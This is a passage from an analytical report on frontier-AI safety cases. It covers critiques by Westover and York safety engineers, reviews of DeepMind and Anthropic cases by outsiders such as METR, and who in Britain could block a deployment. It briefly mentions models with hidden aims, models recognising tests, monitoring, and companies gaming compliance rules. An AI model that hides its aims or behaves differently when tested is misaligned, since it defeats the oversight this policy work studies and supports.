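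Westover has other objections that would apply even if auditors could perfectly identify dangerous deployments. Somebody could steal an unreleased model or the method for making it. He also argues that stopping just before the danger point is risky, like braking only near the edge of a cliff. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this second objection because they apply during training. Westover also acknowledges that safety cases might halt development for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first.

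As a stopgap, Westover would prefer rules such as a ban on using any model for AI research until six months after its creation, or a cap on the computing power that companies spend on such research. An inspector could check these prescriptive rules without deciding whether a model is safe. A company might game them by presenting a heavily retrained model as an old one, or by recording research as product development. But an auditor with access to the company's records would have a better chance of spotting this than of judging a model's hidden aims. The rules would slow safe and dangerous research alike, but Westover accepts this drawback because he thinks slowing down is urgent.

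### The critique from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York want developers to use safety cases but share the worry about paper compliance. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and reputation of safety cases without enough of the engineering. If few of the techniques carry over, the success of safety cases elsewhere is no reason to use them for AI.

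Feakins and colleagues mainly object that safety cases for frontier AI start too late. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design, and maintain it until the system retires. Researchers on frontier AI have mostly described a case that a developer writes once the model exists, to justify releasing it. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not because the aircraft did not crash in tests. A developer could likewise change its training methods early on to limit what a model learns about weapons.

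They also criticize how AI researchers construct arguments. In one published outline, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. An assessor could confirm that the test took place and that the model failed it, but would have no argument to examine on the more important question of whether failing the test means the model is harmless.

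They warn that a safety case written without a proper search for hazards beforehand can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already wanted to believe, as the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft did.

The engine comparison overstates what AI developers know. Engineers have a good idea of which design choices keep an engine from breaking up, but AI developers have much less idea of which training choices produce a model that behaves well in unfamiliar situations. Starting the safety case earlier would help, but for now developers would often have to report that nobody knows whether a particular choice helped.

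### What outsiders found because the arguments were explicit

The best reply to Westover is that outsiders found many of these gaps only because developers had written down their arguments. DeepMind's reviewers could see without access to Gemini that a faulty software update can cause severe harm, but they needed to know that DeepMind was assuming it cannot. If DeepMind had published only its sixteen test results, the reviewers could have criticised the tests but not the premise that made them seem sufficient.

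In its report, Anthropic separated its claims about ability, inclination and safeguards, so METR could say which of them it found persuasive. This gave readers a warning about future models that a simple statement of low risk would not have contained. An auditor's approval alone is also less convincing when anyone can read what the auditor approved.

This reply is limited because DeepMind chose to publish its case, the review appeared the year after, and nothing obliged DeepMind to change anything in response. The Nimrod's safety case was also approved despite visible gaps. A developer may also learn that a vaguer document attracts less criticism, and so have a reason to be less explicit next time. Publication with some minimum of detail would have to be compulsory for all leading developers, or the most candid company would suffer most.

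Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that reviewing arguments should come first. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks developers' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence about the risk, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible. Other developers could then copy methods that work, and scientists with no stake in the industry could form their own views. Readers could also tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies that engaged them.

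Cotra is right that argument alone is of limited use. A careful reader can find a bad premise in an argument, but cannot tell from reading it whether a monitoring system works. METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring fell after it saw examples that were not public. Still, an explicit argument helps people decide which evidence to collect, because it shows which claims the conclusion depends on. DeepMind's reviewers would have learned more from a study of the damage an ordinary employee could do with one approved change than from another test of stealth.

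### Who could refuse a case

A safety case regime also needs someone with the power to block a deployment. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026 by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for frontier AI. Four of these are the lack of a legal requirement for evidence of safety before release, independent verification of developers' safety claims, a definition of acceptable risk, and a power to halt a deployment. If the government filled these four gaps, it would have most of a safety case regime.

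Britain also has AISI, which the Committee regards as a world-class centre of expertise. But AISI is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation, so there is no guarantee that it will see a model before release or that a developer will act when AISI disagrees with the developer's assessment. The Committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. This would fix the problem DeepMind's reviewers had with "severe harm", because a developer could no longer leave the term open to interpretation.

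Several other bodies could do part of the job.

| Who would judge the case | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's senior leaders | Full access and an immediate veto | Their company gains if development continues |
| Private evaluators such as METR | Experience of working inside several developers | Developers control access and what evaluators may publish |
| An industry standards body | Could call on developers' own experts | Its members would be judging themselves and their rivals |
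| Outside researchers | No product to protect | Often see only public documents, and cannot stop anything |
| A government institute such as AISI | Expertise, and a duty to the public | No legal right of access and no power to refuse |

Private evaluators have the most relevant experience. In early 2026 they began to compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily. This work becomes difficult when a developer and an evaluator disagree about access. OpenAI invited Apollo Research to place six evaluators inside the company for four months. In December, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported a complaint by Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training".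 OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, a regulator with a legal right to inspect could rely on that right instead of arguing about access in public.

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms under government supervision. Without government supervision, an AI version would resemble the oil industry's Center for Offshore Safety.

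Outside review may require fewer staff than it seems. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year and write three safety cases per model, one for each main type of risk. At four person-months per case, reviewing all 60 would take 240 person-months, or 20 full-time reviewers. If proper access to models and records tripled the work, the regulator would need 60 reviewers, about half as many people as HSE's offshore division employed. Six full-time reviewers could have finished the DeepMind review in under three weeks, so a thorough reading can be completed within a model's useful life.

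Finding the right 60 people would be harder, but a regulator does not need to match developers in every area of expertise. DeepMind's reviewers found the missing definitions using methods from older industries, and their best counter-example came from an ordinary software failure. Engineers who have assessed railways or reactors could do much of this work after some training.

Judging the tests themselves takes people who know how models behave and how models can recognise a test. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. These specialists would therefore have to keep doing research as well as reviewing cases. AISI already employs such people, which makes it the most plausible starting point for outside review in Britain. It could hire private evaluators for particular investigations,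 as long as it chose them, paid them and controlled what they published.

Even then, a British regulator's reach would be limited, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Parliament could let the regulator keep a model off the British market, but could not stop an American company from training it or using it internally. Only the government of the country where the developer works could refuse permission for that.
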